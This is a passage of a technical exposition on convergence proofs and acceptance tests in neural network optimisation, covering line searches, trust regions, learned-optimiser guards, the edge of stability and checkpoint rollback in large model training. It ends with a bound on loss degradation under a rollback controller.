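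*On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets* (Zou, Long and Gu, 2020) gives a proof of this kind for deep networks without nonlinear activations. Each hidden layer adds a linear function of its input to that input. The first and last layers have fixed random weights, and the hidden weights start at zero. A width of order $kr\kappa^2$ is enough for geometric convergence to the global minimum, where $k$ is the number of outputs, $r$ is the rank of the data, and $\kappa$ is a condition number that measures how unevenly the data spread in different directions. For 10 outputs, rank 100 and $\kappa=10$, this is 100,000 neurons, ignoring constants. The required width doesn't depend on the depth or directly on the number of examples.

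These linear networks have nonconvex losses, but they can represent only linear functions of the input, so linear regression could reach the same minimum directly. For nonlinear networks, Zou and colleagues call the existing width requirements very stringent, typically a high power of the number of examples.

### How wide is wide enough

Later work reduced the dependence on the number of examples. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, study deep classifiers with smooth activations. Let $\rho^*$ be the distance from the initial weights to some target weights with a small enough training loss. With $L$ now standing for the number of hidden layers, their theorem requires the width to satisfy

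$$m\ge4\beta_L^2\,(6\rho^*)^{6L+4},$$

where $\beta_L$ is a constant that depends only on $L$. With high probability over the random start, the training loss after $T$ steps is then at most $4\rho^{*2}/(\eta T)$. This has the same form as the bound for convex losses and is only eight times as large. Close to their starting point, very wide networks are almost as easy to train as a convex problem.

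For three hidden layers and $\rho^*=1$, the exponent is 22 and the required width is about $5.3\times10^{17}\,\beta_L^2$ neurons per layer. Doubling $\rho^*$ multiplies the required width by about 4 million.

Taheri and colleagues describe the width as polylogarithmic in the number of examples $n$, because $\rho^*$ need only be of order $\log n/\gamma$ when the kernel separates the two classes by a margin $\gamma$. The exponent is 22, however, and $(\log n)^{22}$ stays above $n$ until $n$ reaches about $10^{44}$, so the logarithm gives no practical advantage over a bound proportional to $n$ for any data set that an engineer could collect.

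These widths are enough for the proofs but may be much larger than necessary. The theorems don't explain why gradient descent also fits the training data with much narrower networks, as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where the gradient went to zero.

### What the kernel proofs leave out

A network whose weights barely move also barely changes its *features*, the quantities its hidden neurons compute from the input. Training then mainly changes how the network combines its initial random features. Chizat and co-authors, cited by Zou and colleagues, call this *lazy training* and show that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. Kernel proofs therefore can't explain cases where a network succeeds by learning better features.

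Taheri and colleagues show how much this can matter on the *XOR* problem, in which the label depends on whether two particular inputs out of $d$ agree. No single input gives any information about the label. Kernel-based guarantees need about $d^2$ examples and steps, and a width that grows as a power of $d$. Taheri and colleagues prove that a constant-width network with quadratic activations classifies new examples perfectly after $\lceil\log d\rceil$ steps of SGD, using a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. With $d = 1{,}000$, this is at most 10 steps instead of about a million.

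The improvement comes from a learning rate equal to the network's width, which is large enough to move the weights far from their initial values. Glasgow's earlier proof for ReLU networks also used large steps on this problem, but it required a width and a number of steps that grow as powers of $\log d$. Both proofs are specific to XOR data, so they don't provide a method for proving that networks learn features from images or text.

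The kernel proofs also assume small steps. Taheri and colleagues' theorem for deep networks requires a learning rate at which the descent lemma applies, but full-batch training typically reaches the edge of stability, where the lemma fails. Minibatches can also increase the required width. For deep linear networks, Zou and colleagues' general bound for SGD multiplies the required width by logarithmic factors and by the square of the number of minibatches in the data set, which is a million for 1,000 minibatches. When the lowest possible loss is zero, the gradient noise vanishes at the minimum, so they can remove the width's dependence on the target accuracy.

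## Acceptance tests that yield convergence, and what they cost

The convergence proof for gradient descent requires a learning rate below $2/L$, but nobody knows $L$ for a real network. An optimiser can run without knowing $L$ if it measures the loss after each proposed step and keeps the step only if the loss has fallen by enough. Only the proof then uses $L$. The difficulty is deciding how large a decrease to require.

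### Why a lower loss is not enough

Take the loss $f(w)=w^2$ and a rule that keeps any step that lowers it. An optimiser that starts at 2 could visit

$$w_k=(-1)^k(1+2^{-k}),$$

which gives 2, −1.5, 1.25, −1.125 and so on. Call this the alternating run. A one-sided run could instead visit $w_k=1+2^{-k}$, which gives 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. Every step in both runs heads downhill and lowers the loss, so the rule keeps them all. But the alternating run ends up jumping between points near 1 and −1, and the one-sided run converges to 1. The minimum is at 0. Gould, in *Part 2*, of a lecture course on optimisation, gives both examples.

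The two runs have the same losses, 4, 2.25, 1.5625 and so on, but fail for opposite reasons. In the alternating run, every step is longer than 2, while the decrease in loss shrinks towards zero. In the one-sided run, the loss falls substantially relative to the distance covered, but the step lengths ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to only 1, and the minimum is 2 away from the starting point. A rule that compares only losses can't detect either problem, so a better rule must also consider step length.

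### Sufficient decrease

The Armijo rule does this. Let $g$ be the gradient at $w$ and $p$ a direction that points downhill, so that $g\cdot p$ is negative. A step with learning rate $\eta$ passes if

$$f(w+\eta p)\le f(w)+c\,\eta\,g\cdot p,$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The slope at $w$ predicts a fall of $-\eta\,g\cdot p$, and the rule demands at least the fraction $c$ of it. Gould suggests values such as 0.1 or 0.0001.

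In the alternating run, the step from $w_k$ achieves $1/(2^{k+2}+4)$ of the predicted fall. This fraction is an eighth on the first step and a twelfth on the second, so the Armijo rule with $c=0.1$ rejects the second step. With $c=0.0001$, it accepts the first twelve steps and rejects the thirteenth. The one-sided run always achieves at least 87.5% of the predicted fall, so the rule accepts every step with either value of $c$.

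What the one-sided run needs is a lower limit on the length of its steps, and *backtracking* provides one. The optimiser first tries a large learning rate $\eta_0$ and multiplies it by a factor $\tau$ below 1, such as 0.8, until the step passes. For a gradient step, $p=-g$, the descent lemma guarantees a fall of at least $\eta(1-L\eta/2)\lVert g\rVert^2$. This meets the Armijo rule whenever $\eta\le 2(1-c)/L$. The search therefore stops at the latest on the first trial below that threshold, and the accepted learning rate is at least

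$$\eta_{\min}=\min\Bigl(\eta_0,\ \frac{2\tau(1-c)}{L}\Bigr).$$

On $w^2$ with $c=0.1$, $\eta_0=1$ and $\tau=0.8$, the first trial moves $w$ to $-w$, which doesn't lower the loss. The next trial, with step size 0.8, moves $w$ to $-0.6w$ and passes. Each accepted step still changes the sign of $w$, but now $w$ converges to 0.

*Analysis of the Gradient Method with an Armijo-Wolfe Line Search* (2017) describes another way to rule out very short steps, which Wolfe proposed in 1969. Wolfe's test requires the downhill slope at the new point to be noticeably gentler than at the old one. If the slope must fall to at most 90% of its old value, the one-sided run fails the test on its fourth step, from 1.125 to 1.0625.

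### Why the gradients vanish

Sufficient decrease and the lower limit on the learning rate together give a proof. Each accepted gradient step lowers the loss by at least $c\,\eta_{\min}\lVert g_t\rVert^2$, and the total fall can't exceed $\Delta$, the gap between the initial loss and its infimum. Adding up over the whole run gives

$$\sum_{t}\lVert g_t\rVert^2\le\frac{\Delta}{c\,\eta_{\min}}.$$

The squared gradient norms have a finite sum over infinitely many steps, so the gradient tends to zero. Armijo published the first result of this kind in 1966.

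Not knowing $L$ raises the bound on the number of steps by an amount that depends on $c$. In the earlier worked example, with $L=10$ and $\Delta=10$, gradient descent at the ideal learning rate needed at most 2 million steps to reach a gradient of 0.01. With backtracking from $\eta_0=1$ by factors of 0.8, the bound is about 7 million steps for $c=0.1$ and about 6 billion for $c=0.0001$. It would be 2.5 million for $c=\tfrac12$, but a value that high can cause the test to reject good steps. On a one-variable quadratic, the step that lands exactly on the minimum achieves exactly half the decrease predicted from the slope, so any $c$ above ½ would reject it.

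The test also removes the need to assume that a single smoothness constant $L$ holds for all weights, as earlier proofs did. Suppose the loss includes a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, a common way to keep weights small, and the rest of the loss is never negative. Accepted steps never raise the loss, so $\lambda\lVert w_t\rVert^2$ can't exceed the initial loss, and the weights stay inside a fixed ball. If the activation function is smooth, some finite $L$ holds on a slightly larger ball that contains every trial point, and the proof only requires smoothness there.

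If the loss is also analytic, the weights themselves converge. Each accepted step lowers the loss by at least $c\lVert g_t\rVert$ times the distance moved, so the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz argument bounds the length of the path. The penalty and the acceptance rule keep the weights bounded, which Ibragimov and Jentzen had to assume for Adam. But the argument requires the exact loss and gradient over all the data, and the limit may still be a saddle or a poor local minimum.

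Gould (2006) proves in *Notes for Part 2* that the gradient also converges to zero for steps along $-B_t^{-1}g_t$, where $B_t$ is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues stay between two fixed positive numbers. Adam without momentum meets this condition if it uses full gradients and they stay bounded. With momentum, Adam can produce an uphill direction. No sufficiently short step in such a direction satisfies the Armijo rule, so backtracking might never stop.

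### Trust regions

Backtracking chooses a direction first and a length afterwards. A *trust-region method* first sets a radius $r$, the furthest it will move. It then builds a simple model of the loss around the current weights and proposes the step that minimises the model within that radius. UW-Madison's *Lecture 24 trust region* (2025) defines the ratio that decides what happens next:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{actual fall in the loss}}{\text{fall predicted by the model}}.$$

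If $\rho$ exceeds a small threshold, say 0.1, the method keeps the step. Otherwise it rejects the step and tries again with a smaller radius. When the prediction is good, the radius can grow.

On $w^4$ from $w=3$, gradient descent with learning rate 0.1 diverged. A trust-region method with a linear model and a radius of 10 would first propose $-7$. The model predicts that the loss will fall by 1,080, but it rises from 81 to 2,401, so the method rejects the step. With the radius cut to 2.5, the method proposes 0.5. The loss falls by about 81, compared with a predicted 270, and the method accepts the step because the ratio of actual to predicted decrease is 0.3. With a linear model, this test is the Armijo rule, and the threshold for the ratio corresponds to $c$.

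A quadratic model can let a trust-region method leave a saddle point, which a line search along the gradient can't do. At the saddle of $x_1^2-x_2^2$, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent doesn't move. The quadratic model includes the downward curvature, so a trust-region method moves the full distance $r$ along $x_2$, as the UW-Madison lecture points out.

Because the acceptance test uses the true loss, the model that proposes steps can be fairly crude. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, tested this with small neural networks as models of the function to be minimised. Without a network, the optimiser solved 67 of 117 problems to high accuracy. It solved 84 when the network only proposed steps, which the optimiser kept if the true function fell sufficiently, and 65 when the network's gradients replaced the optimiser's own.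 The benefit depended on starting with a weak optimiser, since adding the same network to a stronger trust-region solver reduced the number solved from 88 to 86. These problems had far fewer variables than a deep network has weights, and most had at most 16.

### Letting the loss rise for a while

A proof of convergence doesn't need the loss to fall at every step. Grippo, Lampariello and Lucidi showed this in 1986 with a *nonmonotone* rule, which compares the new loss with the highest of the last $M$ losses instead of the latest one:

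$$f(w_{t+1})\le V_t-c\,\eta_t\lVert g_t\rVert^2,\qquad V_t=\max\bigl(f(w_t),\dots,f(w_{t-M+1})\bigr).$$

If the last five losses were 4, 3, 1, 2 and 1.5 and $M=5$, the next one may rise to almost 4.

Such rises can't continue for ever, because $V_t$ never increases. After $M$ further steps, new losses have replaced every entry in the window, and each lies below the old maximum by the required amount. So every block of $M$ steps lowers $V_t$ by at least $c\,\eta_{\min}$ times the smallest squared gradient in the block. Over $T$ steps this gives

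$$\min_{t<T}\lVert g_t\rVert^2\le\frac{M\Delta}{c\,\eta_{\min}T}$$

when $T$ is a multiple of $M$. The guarantee is $M$ times weaker than the one for the strict rule, and in return the optimiser may cross small ridges. It still can't climb above the highest loss in its window. In the earlier two-variable example of the edge of stability, the loss rose from 0.1 to about 22 before the oscillation died down. A nonmonotone rule would have blocked that rise, however wide its window, because no earlier loss was that high.

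### When the loss measurement contains an error

Near a stationary point, no step lowers the true loss by much, and even a small error in the measured loss can hide the decrease. Backtracking then keeps shortening the step without finding one that passes. If each measurement is off by at most $e$, a common remedy is to loosen the test by adding $2e$ to the right-hand side of the Armijo rule. All steps with $\eta\le2(1-c)/L$ then pass.

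In the worst case, the true loss now changes by at most $4e-c\,\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$ per step, so the test guarantees progress only while

$$\lVert g\rVert^2>\frac{4e}{c\,\eta}.$$

For $e=0.001$, $c=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$, that means a gradient norm above about 0.63, 63 times the target in the worked example. The error in the loss matters so much because the test compares it with the decrease in loss from a single step.

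Measuring the loss on a minibatch creates a different problem, because a step can pass the test without lowering the average loss. Suppose that one minibatch has the loss $(w-1)^2$ and another has $(w+1)^2$, so the average is $w^2+1$, which has its minimum at $w=0$. Backtracking from $\eta_0=1$ by halves accepts a learning rate of ½, which moves $w$ straight to the minimum of the drawn minibatch's loss. The run therefore jumps between 1 and −1 for ever. Each jump passes the test on its own minibatch, but the average loss stays at 2, above its minimum of 1.

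In 2019 Vaswani and colleagues proved convergence for a minibatch version of the Armijo rule. They assumed that the losses are smooth and convex and that a single setting of the weights minimises every minibatch loss. These assumptions exclude this example.

### Random proposals

Comparing losses alone can be enough if the proposals are sufficiently varied. Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, studied methods that draw a random point and move there only if the loss is lower. Their condition concerns any region $A$ of positive volume. If $\mu_k(A)$ is the probability that proposal $k$ lands in $A$, then

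$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\bigl(1-\mu_k(A)\bigr)=0,$$

so the search has no chance of missing $A$ for ever. The loss then converges with probability one to its lowest value, ignoring exceptional sets of zero volume. The two runs on $w^2$ violate the condition because their proposals never enter the interval from −½ to ½.

This result applies to global minima and doesn't require gradients, smoothness or sufficient decrease. It applies even to the one-weight ReLU network stuck at $w=-0.5$, whose loss is 1 at every negative weight. If the proposals add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, one of them eventually crosses zero and lowers the loss. This requires a jump of five standard deviations, which takes about 3.5 million proposals on average. If the noise could never exceed 0.1, the network would stay stuck.

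With more weights, the search takes too long to be practical. Suppose that it draws every weight uniformly from a fixed range, and that good solutions require each weight to lie within a particular tenth of its range. Ten weights take $10^{10}$ proposals on average, and 1,341 weights, the size of a very small network, take $10^{1341}$. *Random Search Algorithms with Sufficient Descent for Minimization of Functions* describes a variant that accepts only improvements above a threshold, which depends on how long the search has already run from the current point.

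### An exact test inside a training run

*Hybrid Neural Network Training with Two-Dimensional Model-Based Subspace Search* (Wang and Xie, 2026) combines this kind of search with Adam. At regular intervals, the method pauses Adam and picks a two-dimensional slice through the space of weights. It fits a quadratic model to the loss on that slice, which takes only a few loss evaluations because a quadratic function of two variables has six coefficients. It then finds the step that minimises the model within a trust region, and accepts that step only if it strictly lowers the loss on a fixed data set.

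Wang and Xie prove that if every step must pass this test, the loss values converge. The proof takes one line, because a sequence that never rises and has a lower bound must have a limit. The theorem holds for any proposed steps, but they state that it does not guarantee a stationary point or convergence of the weights. Both runs on $w^2$ satisfy the theorem, and in both the loss converges to 1.

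Guaranteeing a small gradient requires adding SGD steps. If each step is an SGD step with probability $q$ and a tested subspace step otherwise, the earlier SGD bound on the average squared gradient holds with $qT$ steps instead of $T$. The SGD steps supply all the guaranteed progress, and the test only ensures that the other steps don't undo it, so the bound gives no guarantee at $q=0$. It also doesn't cover Adam, which Wang and Xie used in their experiments.

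Lowering the loss further can also make a small gradient larger, as happens when a run leaves a saddle. So when subspace search follows a phase of SGD, the guarantee applies to a step from the SGD phase, not to the final weights.

In one experiment, Wang and Xie trained a network with 12,866 weights to turn random noise into samples from a given distribution. Subspace search alone made little progress, and its trust region shrank to a radius of $5\times10^{-7}$. Combining subspace search with Adam reached about the same loss as Adam alone, in a single run of each method. With a fixed acceptance set of a million examples, comparing the old and new weights once takes 2 million loss evaluations, the same number as in about 7,800 minibatches of 256. A smaller fixed set would reduce the computation, but the guarantee would then cover only the loss on that set.

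### Testing the direction instead of the loss

An optimiser can also check the proposed direction before it moves. Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, analyse an algorithm of this kind that never evaluates the loss. It draws batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more examples until a known bound $r$ on the error in the batch gradient $h$ is at most $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert h\rVert$. Then it asks the optimiser, which may be Adam, for an update of the form $-\eta u$, and accepts the direction if

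$$h\cdot u\ge\gamma\,\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert.$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the cosine of the largest angle allowed between $u$ and the gradient. If $u$ fails the test, the algorithm uses $h$ instead. In either case, it calculates the learning rate from $h$, $u$, $r$ and the smoothness constant $L$.

By the descent lemma, this choice lowers the loss by at least $\gamma^2\lVert h\rVert^2/8L$. The true gradient is at most $1+\gamma/2$ times as long as $h$, so the fall is also at least a fixed multiple of the true squared gradient. If the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant $\mu$, the gap to the lowest loss shrinks at every step by at least the fraction

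$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{4L(1+\gamma/2)^2}.$$

With $L=10$, $\mu=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the rate is 0.04% per step, so shrinking the gap a thousandfold takes about 17,000 steps. The result holds with any chosen probability below 1, but the assumptions are strong. It requires knowing both $L$ and a bound on the noise in every component of the gradient. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition already rules out saddles and poor local minima, so the acceptance test doesn't have to handle them.

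The batches can also become very large as the gradient shrinks. Suppose a network has a million weights, its gradient noise has a total size of about 1 per example, and we allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of error. A gradient of length 1 then requires a batch of about a thousand examples. When the gradient has shrunk to length 0.1, the batch must contain more than 75,000 examples, which the doubling rule rounds up to 131,072.

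A larger $\gamma$ guarantees more progress per step but rejects more downhill directions. Adam's first step moves every weight by nearly the same amount. If one weight out of 10,000 has a slope of 1 and the others have slopes of 0.001, the cosine between Adam's direction and the gradient is only about 0.11. With $\gamma=0.5$, the algorithm would reject this direction and take a gradient step, even though Adam's direction points downhill. With $\gamma=0.1$, it would accept Adam's direction, but the guaranteed progress would fall from 0.04% per step to about 0.002%.

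The paper's experiments use a different method. Rana and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion weights, by training about 16 million added weights and keeping the rest fixed. Every ten steps, they used a heuristic score based on 32 text sequences to choose between an SGD update and an Adam update. After 100 updates, the loss was 1.087 with this method, 1.167 with Adam alone and 1.294 with SGD alone. This suggests that comparing proposals can lower the loss, but the convergence theorem doesn't apply to these runs because the learning rates were fixed and the score had no proven error bound.

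### Falling back to SGD

*A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022) describes a test for an optimiser that nobody could analyse. It was a *learned optimiser*, a neural network trained to propose updates for another network. On the task it had been trained for, it beat SGD for roughly the first thousand steps, then began to diverge. The guard calculates both the learned update and an SGD update from the same weights, measures the loss after each, and keeps the update with the lower loss.

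With full gradients and a learning rate below $2/L$, the descent lemma guarantees that the gradient step achieves a sufficient decrease. The guard keeps a learned update only if it decreases the loss more than the gradient step would. Summing these decreases as before proves that the gradient converges to zero for any smooth loss with a lower bound. The proof assumes nothing about the learned optimiser.

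Vítků and colleagues prove convergence to the global minimum for strongly convex losses. They add in a footnote that the method converges to a local minimum in the nonconvex case, but their argument doesn't support this. If the learned optimiser makes only bad proposals, the guarded run is gradient descent, and Lee and colleagues' example shows that gradient descent can converge to a saddle.

In practice, the guard let each optimiser take ten steps, then compared them on ten fresh minibatches. The learned optimiser usually raised the loss considerably in its first few steps and lowered it afterwards, so a test after every step would have rejected it before it could help. On CIFAR-10 images, where the learned optimiser diverged at once, the guarded run used SGD from the beginning and trained steadily. On a simple two-dimensional problem with points arranged in spirals, the guarded run eventually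 did better than either optimiser alone.

Measurement error caused one failure. In a run on another simple data set, the loss became so low that the difference in loss between the two candidates was probably smaller than the variation among groups of ten minibatches. After about 20,000 steps, the guard chose the diverging optimiser too often, and the loss began to rise. Using more steps and more minibatches per comparison removed the instability.

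### Why line searches lose to a constant learning rate

Even with exact losses and gradients, requiring the loss to fall at every step can slow training. Roulet, Agarwala and Pedregosa (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Stepsize Tuning and Progressive Sharpening*, trained three kinds of image classifiers on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them at every step. The loss fell steadily with the Armijo rule, but it ended much lower with a constant learning rate close to the highest that didn't diverge, even though it jumped up and down along the way.

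*Stepping on the Edge*, by Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024), extended the comparison to more data sets, architectures and losses, and included a greedy method that minimises a quadratic approximation of the loss along each proposed direction. The line search and the greedy method often lowered the loss more per step than a constant learning rate did, and the line search was sometimes ahead early in training. Over the whole run, both did worse than a well-tuned constant rate.

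The accepted learning rates fell by a factor of about a thousand during training, although every line search began with a guess above the previous rate. The gradient grew less than tenfold, so it could hardly explain the drop. But the sharpness $S$ kept rising, and its product with the learning rate stayed just below 2, the edge of stability.

The Armijo rule itself keeps the run below the edge. On the quadratic loss $\tfrac12Sx^2$, a gradient step passes only if

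$$\eta S\le2(1-c).$$

Every accepted step then shrinks the oscillation along the sharpest direction. This looks like an advantage, but with a constant learning rate the oscillation is what pushes the sharpness back down. Roulet and colleagues describe the interaction with a model that Damian and colleagues had introduced:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta_tS_t)\,x_t,\qquad S_{t+1}=S_t+\eta_t\,(a-b\,x_t^2).$$

The constant $a$ represents progressive sharpening, and $b$ represents the effect of the oscillation $x$. To imitate a line search, the paper sets $\eta_t=1.9/S_t$. Each step then multiplies $x$ by $-0.9$, so the oscillation shrinks toward zero and nothing counteracts the sharpening.

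From that point, $S_t^2$ grows by about $3.8a$ per step. If $a=1$ and the sharpness starts at 20, it reaches about 196 after 10,000 steps, and the learning rate falls from 0.095 to 0.0097. A constant rate of 0.095 would have kept the sharpness near 21. By choosing a good step for the current curvature, the line search leads the run into regions where only shorter steps pass. Shorter steps also require more computation. The 2023 experiments started every search at a learning rate of 1 and multiplied it by 0.8 after each rejection, so reaching 0.001 takes 32 evaluations of the full loss for one step.

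The model leaves out most of what happens in a network, but changing a single factor provides a more direct test of the explanation. For an update direction $u$ and Hessian $H$, Roulet and colleagues set the learning rate to

$$\eta=\sigma\,\frac{-g\cdot u}{|u^\top Hu|}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, this is the greedy method, which reaches the minimum of the quadratic approximation. With $\sigma=2$, it goes twice as far, to the point where the approximation predicts no decrease in loss. In full-batch training, $\sigma=2$ always beat $\sigma=1$ and generally matched or beat a tuned constant rate. The sharpness no longer grew uncontrollably, and the learning rate rose early in training instead of falling. Setting $\sigma=2.0625$ was usually slightly better than $\sigma=2$, but $\sigma=2.5$ generally made training diverge.

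This method gives up the guarantee. On a convex quadratic, $\sigma=1$ is the best choice and anything above 2 can diverge, so no argument based on sufficient decrease can explain why $\sigma=2.0625$ works. In the 2023 experiments, the Armijo line search also performed much better after a milder change, setting $c=0$ and the backtracking factor close to 1, which lets the accepted rate come nearer to the edge.

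### The exception for minibatches

Line searches have done better with minibatches, including in experiments by Vaswani and colleagues. Roulet and colleagues found that the result depends on the batch size. When they trained a fully connected network on all of CIFAR-10, the Armijo rule did well with batches of 1,024 and poorly with batches of 256 and 4,096. With 4,096, the run resembled full-batch training, with rising sharpness and shrinking steps. With 256, the search often accepted the largest learning rate allowed, which was too high for the full training loss.

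They offer two reasons why the line search succeeds at intermediate batch sizes. First, sharpness rises more slowly when the gradients are noisy, so the feedback is weaker. Second, a step that passes the test on one minibatch is typically longer than any that would pass on the full loss, which may keep the run from falling too far below the edge. If so, the line search works at a batch size of 1,024 partly because its steps fail the test on the full loss, which the convergence proof requires them to pass.

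## Rolling back bad updates: the bounded-degradation theorem

A line search tests each step before taking it, but developers of large language models usually let the optimiser run and check afterwards. They periodically save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights and optimiser state, and return to one if the loss jumps. Or's controller rolls back individual updates in the same way, which makes it simple enough to prove results about.

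### How large runs undo damage

In 2022, when Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, the loss spiked about 20 times. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. OPT's developers, who trained another large model that year, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

*K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model with 70 billion weights, describes a program that rolls training back automatically. It rolls back only if every loss in a window of recent steps exceeds a floor and at least one exceeds a higher threshold. The floor filters out spikes that last a step or two, and the higher threshold prevents a restart when the loss is merely on a high plateau. The team ignored narrow spikes because restarts waste computation and because only wide spikes seemed to hurt the model's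 performance on other tasks.

The same team used this design for a model with 375 billion weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a window of 10 steps, a floor of 0.97 and an upper threshold of 1.2, with a check every 30 minutes. Over 450,000 steps, the team went back beyond the latest checkpoint 40 times. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model reads. The finished model's loss curve omits 69% of the spikes from the first phase of training because they occurred on stretches that the team later discarded.

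Other teams use different triggers and remedies. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the developers of the Ling language models skip a single update when they detect a spike, return its data to the queue at random, and lower the learning rate if the spike persists. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small-scale experiment in which training resumed successfully from the average of three checkpoints saved before a collapse. *IntFold* (2025) describes a model that predicts the shapes of biological molecules. During its training, the length of the gradient triggers a return to an earlier checkpoint, and new data is drawn. In the K2-Horizon run, however, unusually large gradients gave little warning of a spike. They raised the odds of one only in the last ten steps before it, when it may already have begun.

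Some spikes need no remedy. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model of biological sequences and structures, reports that the loss always recovered without intervention. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike had essentially the same loss on held-out data. By contrast, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes jumps from which the training loss did not recover by itself. A program cannot determine from the start of a spike alone whether the loss will recover without intervention.

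### Or's controller, line by line

Or's controller doesn't wait to find out. It tests every update as soon as the optimiser proposes it. Let $y(w)$ be the average loss on 16 fixed held-out examples, which Or calls the *probe*. Before training starts, the program measures $y(w_0)$, uses it as the first reference value $\hat y_0$, and stores a snapshot of the weights and optimiser state. At each step $t$ it then does the following:

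1. The optimiser computes an update from the next minibatch, which gives proposed weights $w'$.
2. The program measures $y(w')$.
3. It calculates the difference $y(w')-\hat y_t$, which Or calls the *innovation*.
4. If the difference is at most the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the program keeps the update, so $w_{t+1}=w'$. It saves the new weights and optimiser state as the snapshot and moves the reference a little towards the new measurement:

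$$\hat y_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,\hat y_t+\alpha\,y(w_{t+1}).$$

5. Otherwise it restores the weights and the optimiser state from the snapshot and leaves the reference unchanged.

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance on the loss, whereas in earlier sections it was a target for the gradient. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the reference $\hat y$ follows new measurements. Suppose $\hat y=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$. A proposal with a probe loss of 1.4 passes and raises the reference to 1.04. The limit is now 1.54, so a proposal with a probe loss of 1.6 fails.

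Or's results hold only if the rollback is exact. The program copies each snapshot to the computer's main memory in the background, and the copy must be complete before the optimiser changes the weights again. The snapshot must also contain any other quantities that training changes, such as the running averages in a network's normalisation layers.

Measuring the probe loss adds little computation. A training step takes about three times the computation of a loss evaluation on the same examples, so 16 probe examples add $16/(3\times128)$, or about 4%, to a step with a minibatch of 128. For a very large model, copying the snapshot could be the bigger burden. With Adam, the snapshot contains the weights and two running averages, which take up about 4.5 terabytes for K2-Horizon's largest model at four bytes per number. The K2 team saved a checkpoint only about every 250 steps.

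The training loss depends on which minibatch the program draws, which can cause false alarms, so Or uses held-out examples instead. This matters less in large runs because their minibatches are much bigger; K2-Horizon's largest model used about 34 million tokens in each. And if a model sees each text only once, its loss on a new minibatch is already a held-out measurement, because the program calculates it before training on that text.

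### The theorem and its proof

Or's theorem states that every accepted update satisfies

$$y(w_{t+1})\le\hat y_t+\varepsilon.$$

For the proof, suppose the program accepts the update at step $t$. Then $w_{t+1}=w'$, and the proposal passed the test, so $y(w')-\hat y_t\le\varepsilon$. Adding $\hat y_t$ to both sides gives the result.

The theorem thus restates the acceptance rule. It assumes nothing about the loss, the network or the optimiser, and would hold even if the proposed updates were random numbers. This is useful in practice because nobody has to estimate a smoothness constant. But the theorem gives no information about training beyond the result of the test the program has already run.

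Or states and proves the inequality only for accepted proposals, but it also holds after a rejection, when $w_{t+1}=w_t$. The last accepted measurement exceeded the reference at that time by at most $\varepsilon$. The reference then moved a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that measurement, which left a gap of at most $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$. Later rejections change neither the measurement nor the reference.

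The bound is relative to the reference, which may be well above the current loss. Suppose the probe loss starts at 2.3, drops to 0.3 and stays there for ten accepted updates. With $\alpha=0.1$, the reference has fallen only to about 1.0. A single update may then raise the loss from 0.3 to almost 1.5 and still pass with $\varepsilon=0.5$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the reference steadier but also makes it lag behind the loss for longer.

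### How far the loss can climb

Accepted updates may each worsen the signal slightly, so the engineer also needs a bound for the whole run. Or derives one from the fact that $\hat y_t$ is a weighted average of the starting value and later accepted measurements, and therefore can't exceed the highest of them. Each accepted update can raise that maximum by at most $\varepsilon$. After $N$ steps,

$$y(w_N)\le y(w_0)+N\varepsilon.$$

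A tighter bound follows from tracking the reference itself. Number only the accepted updates, since rejected ones change nothing. An accepted measurement exceeds the reference by at most $\varepsilon$, and the reference moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it, so

$$\hat y_{k+1}-\hat y_k=\alpha\,\bigl(y(w_{k+1})-\hat y_k\bigr)\le\alpha\varepsilon.$$

After $N-1$ accepted updates, the reference is at most $y(w_0)+\alpha\varepsilon(N-1)$. The next accepted update can exceed it by $\varepsilon$, which gives

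$$y(w_N)\le y(w_0)+\varepsilon\bigl(1+\alpha(N-1)\bigr).$$

No better bound is possible from the rule alone. If every accepted measurement exceeds the reference by exactly $\varepsilon$, the signal reaches this limit.

For example, if $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $N=250$, Or's bound permits a rise of 125, and the tighter one permits about 13. Both are useless for a ten-class classifier, because guessing gives a loss of $\log 10$, about 2.3. After 38 accepted updates, the rule could have let a perfect classifier become worse than guessing.

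Limiting the total rise to 0.5 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.019 over 250 updates and about 0.000005 over a million. The smaller tolerance would reject updates for tiny differences in measured loss, so a fixed tolerance can't both ignore ordinary fluctuations and give a useful bound on a long run.

### Which past value to compare with

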